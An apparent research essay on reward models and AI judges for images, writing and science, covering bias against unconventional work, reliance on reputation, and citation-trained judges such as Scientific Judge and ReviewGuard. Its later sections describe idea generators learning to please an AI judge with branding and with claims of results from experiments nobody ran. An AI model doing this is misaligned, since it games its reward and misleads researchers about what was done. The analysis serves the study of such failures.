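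Guo and colleagues tested whether reward models give lower scores to unconventional pictures even when a user asks for one. They took 300 captions from COCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. For each caption, they picked two to four visual qualities, such as lighting or color, and had an AI model rewrite the caption to request the version of those qualities that is considered bad under rating guidelines. One of the resulting prompts was for a blurry, noisy, flat picture of a pizza.

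Image generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The reward models scored both against the rewritten prompt. Guo and colleagues used a large AI model, whose decisions agreed well with people's, to decide which picture actually fit that prompt better.

| Model | Trained on human preferences? | Chose the better-fitting picture |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5% |
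| CLIP | No | 91.3% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP only measure how well a picture matches a text. ImageReward is BLIP trained further on human rankings, so the drop from 96.5% to 76.2% probably comes from that training. HPSv3 starts from a different, larger model, so its comparison with BLIP is less direct, but a larger model is unlikely to have interpreted the prompts incorrectly.

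The table is better evidence about the models' bias than about their understanding. The unconventional picture was usually the right answer because a generator had made it for that prompt. A model that gave odd pictures high scores would therefore have done very well. PickScore's 85% shows that training on present-day raters doesn't always produce a strong penalty for odd pictures.

Guo and colleagues found a similar bias against unhappy faces. They generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher only 19% of the time for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so 96%, 79% and 95% of the time. HPSv3 also tends to score attractive faces higher. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.35 between HPSv3's scores for real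 photographs and beauty ratings of the people in them.

A generator trained on such scores can develop the same biases. DanceFlux is a version of the image generator Flux trained partly on HPSv2.1. About 64% of the time, the picture it made from an unconventional prompt was no more unconventional than the one it made from the ordinary caption. Training another generator on PickScore did less harm. It made the pictures more polished without clearly reducing how often the generator followed the unconventional prompts.

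These tests measure whether a model does what the user asked, using images such as a blurry pizza rather than overlooked masterpieces. They do show that some reward models, like the toy model, penalize unconventional work, and that they do so even when the prompt requests it.

### Scores for real paintings

HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* (1893) at 5.23, while polished AI-generated pictures typically get about 10 to 15. Guo and colleagues add in a conference presentation of the same work that Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* (1904) gets 1.73.

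Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 paintings from LAPIS, a dataset for research on taste in art. The average was 5.86, only 0.63 points above the score for Munch's *The Scream*, which makes that score much weaker evidence of the Salon Effect than it first appears. HPSv3 seems to give paintings low scores whether or not they are famous, so we can infer very little from the result about how it would rank Munch against a forgotten painter of the 1890s. Matisse's score is well below the average, but it is for only one picture.

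The low average could have several causes unrelated to merit. HPSv3 is meant to compare pictures made for a prompt, and most users don't ask for cracked varnish or visible brushwork. An AI model wrote the captions for the LAPIS paintings, and they may not resemble what users type. Scores for different prompts are also not strictly comparable, since raters normally choose between pictures made for the same prompt.

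Guo and colleagues tried to rule out the explanation that the models can't recognize what the paintings show. BLIP gave the paintings a matching score of 0.996 with their own captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones. This is good evidence that BLIP can recognize the content of paintings, but it isn't evidence about HPSv3.

A further test used 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain, harsh exposure and similar effects. For each one, an image generator made a clean picture of the same subject. HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, even though the prompt asked for the effect that the photograph had. Here too, the photograph and the generated picture differ in more than the effect.

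A better test would use matched pairs of paintings, as Cutting did, each with one painting that critics came to admire and one they forgot. If HPSv3 scored the admired paintings no higher, it would be missing whatever later judges valued. If it scored them lower, that would be good evidence of mistargeting. The current results don't distinguish these possibilities from a general tendency to give old paintings low scores.

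### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, examined much more recognized art. They studied the LAION-Aesthetics predictor, a small model that predicts how much people would like a picture, on the 1-to-10 scale its raters used. It isn't strictly a reward model, because it learned from ratings of single pictures instead of choices between two. But developers have used it to evaluate image generators and to select their training pictures, including for the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion.

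Christoph Schuhmann, a German high school teacher who founded the nonprofit LAION, built the predictor on his own. He trained it on three sets of pictures and chose its design largely by his own taste, as he explains in a video. The ratings came from rather different people:

- **Photographers.** About 60% of the pictures came from an English-language photo competition website. Each had ratings from about 210 people on average.
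- **AI enthusiasts.** About 34% were AI-generated pictures that 294 volunteers had rated. The 50 most active gave 87% of the ratings, and most pictures had a single rating.
- **LAION volunteers.** The remaining 6% were pictures of logos and the like, and 18 people rated them.

The competition's voters judged how well a photograph suited a theme, so their votes measured something different from the other ratings. Schuhmann also trained on the average vote, which hides disagreement. If half the voters give a strange photograph 9 and the other half give it 1, its average is 5, the same as a photograph that everybody finds ordinary. The researchers who compiled the competition data had noticed that photographs with widely spread votes tended to be "non-conventional", but the average doesn't record that spread.

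Taylor and colleagues ran the predictor on 81,444 pictures from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of art. Developers often treat a score of 6.5 as the mark of a high-quality picture.

| Artist | Pictures | Scoring 6.5 or more | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Édouard Cortès | 214 | 208 | 7.09 |
| Antoine Blanchard | 170 | 168 | 6.94 |
| Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 | 5.51 |
| Andy Warhol | 107 | 0 | 5.22 |
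| Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 | 5.17 |

Cortès and Blanchard painted pleasant, realistic city scenes. Art historians would call the other three far more important, so training a generator to score well on this predictor would push its output far from what historians value. However, because Taylor and colleagues chose these artists from the top and bottom of the list, the table doesn't show that more famous artists generally score lower. They published the scores for every artist, so somebody could check this against a measure of reputation, such as how often books reproduce each artist's work.

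The predictor also gives high scores to some very famous art. Of 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher, and 55 of those are by the Japanese printmakers Hokusai and Hiroshige. Impressionism has one of the highest median scores of any style in WikiArt, at 5.89, though few people besides Caillebotte wanted to buy it when it was new. Today's raters grew up with Impressionist posters and calendars, and their taste matches the later judgment of it.

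Delay doesn't seem to explain all of the gap between these raters and the canon. Cubism is more than a century old, but its median is only 5.50, and Abstract Expressionism's is 4.96. Amateur photographers and AI enthusiasts may want different things from a picture than critics do, and may still want them in 2051. A developer who cares about the later verdict of informed people would need to use different raters as well as collect ratings later.

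The predictor evidently gives low scores to photographs of objects, wherever they come from. This probably explains much of the pattern in the museum results, which Taylor and colleagues interpret as a bias toward Western art, with Japan as an exception. They accept that it may explain part of the pattern. No picture from the Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman departments reached 6.5, nor did any from the department for Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. But none of the 7,260 pictures of arms and armor or the 6,887 of medieval art reached 6.5 either, and only one of the 37,709 pictures of European sculpture and decorative arts did.

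### Do writing models agree with expert writers?

For stories and essays, researchers have mostly compared reward models' scores with the judgments of living readers. They have also tested AI judges, which are general-purpose language models prompted to evaluate a text.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models and AI judges on 1,800 pairs of AI-written texts in English and Chinese, all free of obvious errors. Trained annotators had scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. On average, four ordinary reward models picked the higher-scored text 52.7% of the time and 14 AI judges did so 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing.

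Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing did better. The abstract gives their accuracy as 81.8%, but that is the best model's result in English. The three models average about 65% across both languages. The 52.7% figure may also be unreliable. The English results for two of the four ordinary models are identical in seven of eight genres, which looks like a copying error, and one of those two models is designed to score mathematics.

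Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, assembled 4,729 judgments of writing, more than half of them by experts. They also trained a reward model on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and professional writers' edited versions of them. The table shows how often several models, most of them now old, agreed with the human choice.

| Model | AI text against human text | Two human writers | Public votes on AI answers | All judgments |
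|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, an AI judge | 7.5% | 47.7% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| o3, an AI judge that reasons first | 67.7% | 67.5% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 90.3% | 34.0% | 55.8% | 60.5% |
| Reward model trained on expert edits | 99.8% | 67.3% | 51.0% | 74.3% |

GPT-4o almost always chose the AI text when experts preferred the human one. In one example, an AI judge ranked a machine-written paragraph above a passage by Annie Ernaux, the 2022 Nobel laureate in literature. The trained reward model showed none of this bias, perhaps because AI writing has recognizable patterns and the experts had edited many of them out.

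The comparisons between human writers matter more here. They pair passages by award-winning authors with imitations by writing students, so both texts are competent and neither has the habits of AI writing. Skywork's choices matched the experts' only 34% of the time, which is clearly worse than guessing. Its developers may have trained it on so many AI answers that it penalizes whatever distinguishes an award-winning author's prose from a careful imitation.

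The reward model trained on expert edits did no better than chance at predicting the public's votes. Similarly, trained and general readers of AI prose leaned in opposite directions. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) suggests one cause. An AI judge's scores for the novelty of a text's phrasing helped predict both expert and public preferences, but its scores for whether the phrasing made sense in context helped predict only the public's. Experts may tolerate or enjoy odd phrasing that puts other people off.

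A reward model can learn the taste of a particular audience fairly well. *LitBench* (2025) takes its labels from votes on stories posted to Reddit. Its trained reward models agreed with those labels about 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best AI judge. *UniCreative* (2026) reports 80.7% for a newer model. However, Reddit votes come within days, from whoever happens to be reading.

AI judges are harder to trust when they haven't been trained for the job. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) compared 100 human stories with 100 AI ones. Human readers found them about equally creative, rating the human stories 3.16 out of 5 and the AI stories 3.27. The AI judge gave every AI story a 5 for creativity. Its surprise scores for the human stories had almost no correlation with the readers' scores (0.01), which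 suggests it may be poor at finding original work. Asking the judge to rank the stories might have worked better, since a judge that gives nearly everything full marks can't separate good from excellent.

Written instructions may not fix the problem, because people can't fully explain what they like. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million judgments from everyday settings, including votes, editors' decisions and awards. They compared models trained directly on these judgments with models that could use only written criteria and simple programs. In mathematics, code, law and journalism, written criteria captured at least 85% of what the models trained directly on judgments could predict. In humor, creative writing and peer review, they captured between 61% and 85%. The rest presumably reflects judgments like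 that of a critic who says a story works but can't explain why.

### Famous passages and reputation

An AI judge can seem to have good taste in classic literature because its training data includes what critics say about the classics. *WebNovelBench* (2025) used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to score Chinese fiction and found that classic novels consistently scored high. It takes this as confirmation that the method detects literary merit, but the model's training data very probably included the novels and much praise for them.

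Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, looked for this problem directly. He gave DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning, 30 texts ranging from literary classics to anonymous forum posts. The classics were openings of novels by Toni Morrison, Gabriel García Márquez, Kazuo Ishiguro, Virginia Woolf and James Baldwin. The model named the source of each opening in its reasoning, except for Baldwin's *Giovanni's Room*. The four openings whose sources it named averaged 9.5 out of 10, and Baldwin's got 8.

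Moëll then wrote imitations of the five authors with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the imitations averaged 7.8 and the originals 9.3. As he says, a researcher's imitation of Woolf is bound to be worse than Woolf, so this gap doesn't separate the effect of quality from that of fame. The imitation of Morrison averaged 9.0, the score that the opening of *Beloved* got in the first run. Either the imitation is remarkably good or the judge is responding to the surface of Morrison's style.

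His other test damaged famous passages in controlled ways. Replacing words with plainer ones, so that "124 was spiteful" became "124 was mean", lowered scores by only 0.4 points on average. Simplifying everything at once lowered them by 5.6. Moëll takes the large drop as a sign that the judge isn't just rewarding famous texts. I'm less sure, because a passage becomes harder to recognize as more of it changes, and a judge that relied entirely on fame would produce a similar pattern. Moëll accepts that recognition remains a serious problem and suggests testing good prose by accomplished but little-known authors. He had no human readers for comparison.

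Poetry has produced the most impressive agreement with experts. In *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025) used 90 poems. A third came from *Poetry*, a leading magazine, a third from lesser magazines, and a third from a beginners' forum where nobody had praised them. In an earlier study, untrained readers had tended to rank the poems from lesser venues higher for quality (a correlation of −0.33 with the order of the venues). Claude 3 Opus, ranking 15 poems at a time, reached a correlation of 0.87.

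But the prompt asked the model to list each poem with its author and title, so it may have seen the names. It may also have seen the poems from *Poetry* during training. Telling a leading magazine's poems from those on a beginners' forum is also much easier than choosing between two poems that the magazine's editors are considering. Even a perfect score would show agreement with the editors' judgment at the time of publication, which is better informed than the untrained readers' but still early.

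Chakrabarty and colleagues deliberately built reputation into their reward model. They added to its training data 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each labeled 10 out of 10, and 80 paragraphs by writing students, labeled 7.5. The model gave 50 passages by award-winning authors a median score of 8.9, while AI models writing from short prompts got medians between 4.8 and 6.6. The five authors had written some of those test passages, which must have helped. Still, the result suggests that a few labels can teach a model to separate prizewinning prose from AI prose. It doesn't show that the model could recognize a future writer of Ernaux's stature, who might write like none of the five.

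The image model HPSv3's scores for Munch seem unaffected by his fame, and they are useless as a guide to what critics think of him. An AI judge of writing may instead score Morrison's work based heavily on her reputation. It would then look very accurate on old books but fail on new ones, which have no reputation yet.

### When pleasing users now is the right aim

Most developers of these models wanted to produce pictures and answers that users would like, not to predict art history, and Guo and colleagues agree that the models' behavior isn't a technical failure. Someone who needs a picture for a birthday invitation will use it this week and never look at it again, so that person is the best judge of it and later opinion is irrelevant. Developers can also find out quickly whether users like the results, which is an advantage over any target that takes 25 years to check.

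They could add that a default has to suit most people. Guo and colleagues reply that this shouldn't come at the expense of people with unusual tastes, especially when they have said what they want. They also show that Google's image generator Nano Banana can serve both groups, since it makes conventionally attractive pictures by default and strange ones on request. A reward that gave enough weight to following the prompt would do the same without having to predict future judgments of quality.

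Pleasing users now is a worse aim when they want work that will last. A novelist who asks for criticism of an unusual draft could get bad advice from a model trained on public votes, and the harm would be hard to notice because the smoother draft would probably also please its first readers. But training on expert edits instead would serve everyone else less well, if the 51% agreement with public votes is any guide.

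The case for caution is strongest for filters on training data, because users can ask a generator to ignore its default style but can't get a kind of picture that was left out of its training data. If developers keep only pictures that score 6.5 or more, they keep nearly all of the Cortès pictures and one of the 762 Picassos. Guo and colleagues also worry that people surrounded by polished pictures will come to expect them, and that these people's choices will then train the next reward model. They have no data on whether this is happening, but it would be an example of the steering that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe.

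## Reward models trained on citation counts

A developer who distrusts current raters' taste can train on what a community later did with a work. In 2026, for example, three research teams used citation counts to train AI systems that judge papers or ideas. Two of the teams then each trained a language model to write research ideas that the team's judge would score highly.

Reward models trained on citation counts are the most direct attempts so far to replace first reactions with a later response, but that response often came only a year or two after the paper.

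### Learning which paper gets more citations

Tong and colleagues formed 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million papers posted on the website arXiv through 2024. The two papers in a pair come from the same subfield and about the same date, because otherwise a model could do well just by learning that older papers and papers in crowded fields have more citations. One paper in each pair has at least 8 more citations than the other, and the difference is at least 30% of the more cited paper's count. About 83% of the pairs are from physics.

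They used the pairs to train a language model they call Scientific Judge. It reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning, and names the one it expects to have more citations. Training repeats three steps:

1. The model writes eight answers about the same pair.
2. An answer earns 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average of the eight and makes the better answers more likely.

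In testing, the judge saw every pair twice, with the papers' order swapped, and got credit only if it was right both times. Random guessing would score 25%. The best version scored 82.7% on 1,000 pairs kept out of training, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, a general model without this training, scored 81.6%, a difference of 11 pairs that could easily be luck. Training on citations brought a fairly small open model up to the level of a leading general one.

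### An unlimited future and a short record

Tong and colleagues define the impact of a paper p as the sum of all the citations it can expect to receive:

I(p) = Σ E[cₜ(p)], for t from 1 to infinity

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. Under this definition, a paper that everyone ignores for forty years and then cites constantly gets full credit. It can even rank two papers whose totals both grow forever, if the difference between the totals approaches a limit or keeps growing.

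The labels are based on the citations a paper has received so far, even if the paper is recent. The prompt gives the date as December 10, 2025, and the judge has to pick the paper with the higher count. By that date, a paper from 1995 has had thirty years to collect citations, while one from late 2024 has had about one year.

The fast and slow papers in the earlier example of citation growth have equal impact by this definition, because they eventually receive the same number of citations. But after five years their counts differ enough for the two to qualify as a training pair, and the label would teach the judge that the fast paper is better.

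Training and testing on old papers may not solve this, because the judge may have already learned their reputations, as AI judges of writing have learned those of famous novels. Its reasoning about a pair from 2018 includes the claim that the software library Open3D has more than 10,000 citations. Its reasoning about a physics paper from 2010 includes the claim that the method has become a standard tool. In both cases the judge is recalling, correctly or not, what happened after publication. Tong and colleagues break down their main results by field but not by the age of the papers, so it's unclear how much memory helped.

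Their test on 904 pairs of papers from 2025 avoids most of this problem. The judge had trained only on papers from 2024 and earlier, and it scored 83.1%, up from 71.7% before training. The underlying language model came out at the end of July 2025, so it could have seen some of these papers. But on the 194 pairs from September to December, the judge still scored 81.4%, compared with 69.6% before training. This is real forecasting. (Tong and colleagues had reported 78.2% on 2025 papers in March 2026, with a different set of pairs.)

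The forecast covers a very short period, though. Tong and colleagues took the citation counts on July 22, 2026, when the oldest of these papers was less than 19 months old. In computer science and physics, the winner of a pair needed a lead of at least 32 citations by that date. A paper that was slow to gain recognition could therefore appear in this test only as the loser of a pair.

Hindsight may therefore affect the judge's long-term labels, and the tests that exclude hindsight cover only short periods. Nobody has yet shown that the judge can predict a paper's reputation twenty years ahead when its training data could not have revealed the outcome. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some papers become influential late and suggest modeling how citations develop over time.

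### Lasting importance or present appeal

The judge also did well on measures other than citations:

| What the judge had to predict | Pairs | Gap between the papers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 1,000 | at least 32 citations | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | at least 32 or 12 citations, depending on field | 71.7% | 83.1% |
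| Reviewers' ratings | 611 | median of 6.1 rating points | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention | 599 | at least 96 points | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology papers | 160 | median of 134 citations | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The ratings come from ICLR, a machine learning conference. The attention scores come from Altmetric, a service that tracks mentions of papers in news, social media, patents and policy documents.

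The judge's highest score, 88.5%, is on reviewers' ratings, which it never trained on, but the tests aren't equally hard. For the ICLR test, Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, and kept only the top and bottom tenth by rating. One pair matches a paper rated 10 with a paper rated 0. Many careful readers would rank that pair correctly, so the score doesn't show that the judge is better at predicting reviewers' ratings than citations. The biology result is also weaker than it looks, because training helped the judge get only nine more of the 160 pairs right, even though the papers in each pair were far apart in citations.

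Reviewers rate a paper before anyone has had time to use it, and online attention usually comes early too. A model would do well on all of these tests whether it had learned only what makes a paper appealing now or had learned to recognize lasting importance, since important papers often impress people early as well.

The judge's written reasons suggest that it favors papers with present appeal. When it compared Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models with a paper about extracting structured information from text, it called the second paper a strong research contribution but correctly chose Google's, citing "brand power" among other things. In another pair, it correctly chose a report on a high-scoring language model over a paper with formally verified proofs. Tong and colleagues approve of how it avoided "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". That helps in predicting citations,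 but a reward built on the same preference would discourage rigorous work in small fields.

The judge also lost credit for choosing a paper with a new benchmark and a new method over an overview of YOLOv11, a popular system for detecting objects in pictures. Many scientists would consider that choice reasonable, but the overview had more citations. A model's stated reasons don't always reveal what determined its answer, so these cases are suggestive at most.

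Training raised the judge's accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in two tests. The first used 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist and came from the same quarter and subfield. The second used another 245 pairs of papers on closely similar topics. The judge must therefore have learned something more specific than which authors and subjects are popular.

Other researchers have already started using the judge. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) used it to assess the likely impact of research proposals and found that it agreed with human annotators in 46 of 60 comparisons. The paper treats this as evidence that the judge can stand in for experts. But the annotators were rating the proposals in the present, so the judge's agreement with them is only weak evidence that it can predict the later verdict.

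A more revealing test would use pairs in which one paper had more citations after two years and the other had more after twenty. If a judge responds to lasting importance, it should choose the paper that led at twenty years; if it responds to present appeal, it should choose the other.

### Ideas written for a judge

Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of the judge to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research. Given the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025, it writes eight follow-up ideas, each with a title and abstract. The judge compares all 28 pairs of ideas, and each idea's reward is the share of its seven comparisons that it wins, so one that beats five others gets 5/7. Because the reward is purely relative, an idea that beats the other seven gets a 1 even if all eight are poor.

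Tong and colleagues asked three AI models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) to compare the trained model's ideas with those it produced before training. The majority favored the trained model's idea 81.5% of the time. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the ideas. The evaluators were also given the same prompt as the judge used in training, which asked which "paper" would have more citations. The result therefore mostly shows that ideas optimized to score well with one AI judge also score well with three others.

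Much of the gain didn't depend on citations. When the researchers used the untrained judge to give the rewards, the resulting ideas still won 73.0% of the time, so training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points.

To defend the evaluators, Tong and colleagues report that the same three-model vote identifies the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time. But the abstract of a real paper describes finished work. Scientific Thinker writes its abstracts in the same style, and one of them includes the claim that its method improved results in mathematics, coding and science, although no one had run the experiments. Gemini 3 Pro chose that idea partly because it was "better-branded". It is much easier for a model to get better at writing claims and names than at doing science.

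The AI proposals in the study by Si, Hashimoto and Yang lost their advantage once researchers carried them out, which is one reason to distrust scores for unexecuted ideas. *HindSight* (2026) uses a different test, comparing 200 AI-generated ideas with papers that appeared afterward and giving credit for closely matching a high-impact one. Ideas that an AI judge had rated as more novel were less likely to match a real paper (a correlation of −0.29).

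That is a useful warning about AI judges, but using the matching score to reward originality would be a mistake, because an idea that matches nothing scores zero whether it is useless or twenty years early.

### ReviewGuard's two-year window

In *ReviewGuard*, Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write peer reviews with ratings that predict citations. They first trained it to imitate human reviews from machine learning conferences. The model then wrote four reviews for each of 5,567 accepted papers, and the reward for each review depended on how its rating compared with the paper's citations. The researchers asked the model about a paper's influence over the next 5 to 10 years, but they say they counted citations over two years.

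If a paper has c citations and the review gives it a rating r from 1 to 10, the reward is:

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7

Any value below 1 becomes 1, and any value above 14 becomes 14. The term min(10, c/5) is the rating that a paper with c citations supposedly deserves. Every five citations add a point, up to 10 points at 50 citations. The extra 4 is a bonus for recognizing a very highly cited paper.

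| Citations | Justified rating | Reward for rating 1 | for 5 | for 8 | for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 8.92 | 1.72 | 1 | 1 |
| 25 | 5 | 2.8 | 10 | 4.6 | 1 |
| 60 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 6.4 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10.4 | 14 |

Suppose a paper has 2 citations after two years, then becomes a classic when researchers in another field discover it in its tenth year. A review that rates it 1 earns 10 − 1.8 × 0.6 = 8.92. A review that correctly predicts its importance and rates it 8 gets 10 − 1.8 × 7.6 = −3.68, which is raised to the minimum reward of 1. If the model's four reviews give ratings of 1, 3, 5 and 8, their rewards are 8.92, 5.32, 1.72 and 1, so training makes the two harshest reviews more likely and the two most favorable ones less likely.

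Less extreme delays also lower early ratings. In Reia and Fontanari's study of physics papers, the slowest group received about 7% of its fifty-year citations in the first two years. A paper that followed this pattern and received 200 citations over fifty years would have 14 after two years, and the formula would justify a rating of only 2.8.

The reward also discourages high ratings for risky papers, even when their success would show within two years. Suppose a paper has a one-in-three chance of getting more than 150 citations and will otherwise get 2. A rating of 10 earns 14 a third of the time and 1 the rest of the time, for an average of 5.33. A rating of 1 averages 6.28, so the best strategy is to give the lowest possible rating to a paper with a good chance of being highly cited. Highly novel papers tend to fit this pattern, since they are overrepresented among both the most and the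 least cited.

In practice, training did not bring the model's ratings fully in line with the formula. Among the rejected papers in Rasool and colleagues' test set, a group averaging 5.8 citations got an average rating of 5.37, while the formula implies about 1.2. The training objective also penalizes moving far from the first-stage model, which probably limits the damage.

### The 1,000 most-cited rejected papers

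Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. For the 1,000 with the most citations, they report that ReviewGuard's ratings had a correlation of 0.776 with later citations, compared with 0.492 for the human reviewers and 0.681 for the first-stage model.

An editor can't select papers this way, because nobody knows at submission which thousand will be cited most. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation was 0.612, and Rasool and colleagues give no human figure for comparison. Some of the 1,000 papers have too few citations to fit the researchers' label, "impactful rejects". The top hundred average 214 citations, the fifth hundred 15, and the last hundred about 6.

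The human correlation of 0.492 also looks odd. Human reviewers gave the most cited hundred papers an average score of 5.32, the fifth hundred 5.25 and the least cited hundred 5.06. With a correlation near 0.5, one would expect the averages to rise much more clearly with citations.

The two-year window is also doubtful. The test papers are submissions from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers collected the citations in December 2025. A paper that first appeared in 2025 can't have had two years of citations by then, although one posted as a preprint in 2023 could. According to an appendix, test papers had one to three years to collect citations and training papers had three to seven. If so, 50 citations meant something different depending on a paper's age, and the model may have learned partly from the papers' ages.

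Other details conflict too. The paper gives 20,861 as both the size of the dataset and the number of papers used in the first training stage, which would leave none for testing. It also reports a correlation of 0.427 for ReviewGuard on accepted papers (0.18 for human reviewers), but these papers come from the same 5,567 used in the second training stage. In a comparison with other systems, DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.748 with no citation training. According to an appendix, this comparison used accepted papers, yet the table lists ReviewGuard at 0.776 instead of 0.427. Relying on any of the exact figures would be unwise until someone repeats the work.

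Hindsight may explain some of ReviewGuard's success. The paper's leading example is MMBench, a test for AI models that process both images and text. Human reviewers rated it 5.25 on average, ReviewGuard rated it 7.7, and it later received 1,618 citations. But ReviewGuard's review contains the statement that MMBench "has quickly become a de-facto standard benchmark", which no reviewer of the original submission could have known.

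Rasool and colleagues also count how many rejected papers with at least 120 citations would have passed a cutoff of 7. ReviewGuard would have passed only 10.2% of them, and human reviewers 1.8%. But a more generous reviewer passes more papers at a fixed cutoff, and ReviewGuard's ratings on the 1,000 papers were almost a full point higher on average than the human ones. Comparing rankings is fairer because generosity doesn't affect them. ReviewGuard's top 40% of papers received a share of all citations about 13.6 percentage points larger than the human reviewers' top 40%.

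The researchers intend ReviewGuard as an extra signal for editors, who would take a second look when its rating differs from the reviewers' by 1.5 points or more. That seems a reasonable use for a system that catches a few popular papers early. It would do little to help a paper that people will ignore for ten years, because training rewarded the model for rating such papers low.

### Citations per year

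Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, used longer citation records. They took computer science papers from 2010 to 2024, counted each paper's citations as of March 10, 2026, and divided the count by the paper's age. They then sorted the papers into five levels, from at most 0.32 citations a year to 40 or more.

Averaging citations per year since publication accounts for delayed recognition better than a two-year window does. Suppose a paper from 2010 had no citations for ten years and then 60 a year for six. Its 360 citations over 16 years average 22.5 a year, which puts it in the second-highest level. The newest papers are still judged on a short period, because a paper from 2024 had only 14 to 26 months to collect citations.

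A language model extracted a research goal and an idea from each paper, leaving out the results. The reward model then predicted the level from the goal and the idea. It was exactly right 48.0% of the time and within one level 90.6% of the time. GPT-5, without training on this task, was exactly right 27.7% of the time, and guessing would be right about 20% of the time.

Much of this success may come from the popularity of certain topics. Kale and colleagues also trained simple models based only on which words appeared, and one of these was right 34.5% of the time from the goal alone and 36.2% with the idea added. But during training, the reward model is used to choose among several ideas for the same goal, and the goal's popularity doesn't help with that. The researchers didn't report their full reward model's accuracy on goals alone, which would show how much it learned about ideas.

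They criticize Tong and colleagues for comparing papers with different goals, since a popular topic or impressive results could decide the outcome. The criticism is good, but their own data contain one idea per paper, so their reward model would also rarely have been trained on two ideas for the same goal. They did make a real improvement by removing results from the training descriptions.

They too trained an idea generator and had AI models evaluate it. By majority vote, the evaluators judged 51.7% of its ideas impactful relative to a real paper's idea, up from 30.7% before training. Approval rates for the trained model's ideas varied widely between evaluators, from 19.9% for GPT-5.1 to 81.8% for GPT-4.1. The percentages are therefore not meaningful, though the ranking may be, since every evaluator preferred the trained model.

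One sample idea, for detecting fake faces, has a named architecture with many named parts and claims state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, though nobody had tested it on either. This suggests that the generator may have learned to include such names and claims. The reward model had trained on descriptions without results, so it had little chance to learn to discount a claim like this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton saw a similar problem when optimization produced outputs unlike those in a reward model's training data.

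### Gaming and AI-written citations

If journals or funders started using these scores, authors would have a reason to raise them. Rasool and colleagues warn of citation-chasing, and Kale and colleagues worry that people could use such models to produce ideas that attract attention instead of adding knowledge. The easiest way to raise a score would be to keep rewording the abstract until the model rates it higher, without changing the research.

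Authors could also manipulate the labels. ReviewGuard's formula treats 50 citations as enough for a perfect rating. If 51 papers all cited one another, each would have 50 citations before anyone else had read them.

A judge that sees only the finished text is particularly easy to fool. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that such a judge can favor an idea because its write-up hides the earlier work it draws on, and describes a case where an AI judge took a citation as a sign of unoriginality. It also tested a judge on 26 pairs, each containing the real next step in a research project and an AI model's quick rewrite of the starting idea. The judge chose the real step 13 times and the rewrite 9 times, hardly better than chance.

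Even without deliberate gaming, the meaning of citations may change as AI systems write more papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave language models sets of real papers, with signs of prestige hidden, and limited how many they could cite. Models from different companies tended to pick the same papers. The researchers found no such shared preference among human experts who chose from the same sets. Even the best mixture of models kept more than half of the extra concentration of citations.

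The models' preference was predictable from a paper's title and abstract, which are also Scientific Judge's inputs. If AI systems choose a growing share of references, a judge trained on new citation counts will partly learn what AI systems tend to cite. A generator trained on that judge would then write abstracts to match those preferences. This would be another case of steering, and the judge's accuracy could rise without any improvement in foresight. The benchmark doesn't show how much this has happened in published science, where human authors can accept or reject the references an AI system suggests.

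Developers could avoid the problem by using only citations from before AI writing tools became common. But those citations are to older papers, and today's models may have been trained on text that shows how influential those papers became.

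## Ways to aim at a later verdict, and how far they have been tested

A judge trained on recent text may already contain the reputations it is supposed to predict. Researchers can avoid this by training a language model from scratch only on text written up to a past date. They could then use this period model to test whether a judge limited to the past can pick out work that was new at the time and that people would value fifty years later.

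### A backtest starting in 1913

One version of the test would have four steps:

1. Train a language model only on text written by the end of 1913.
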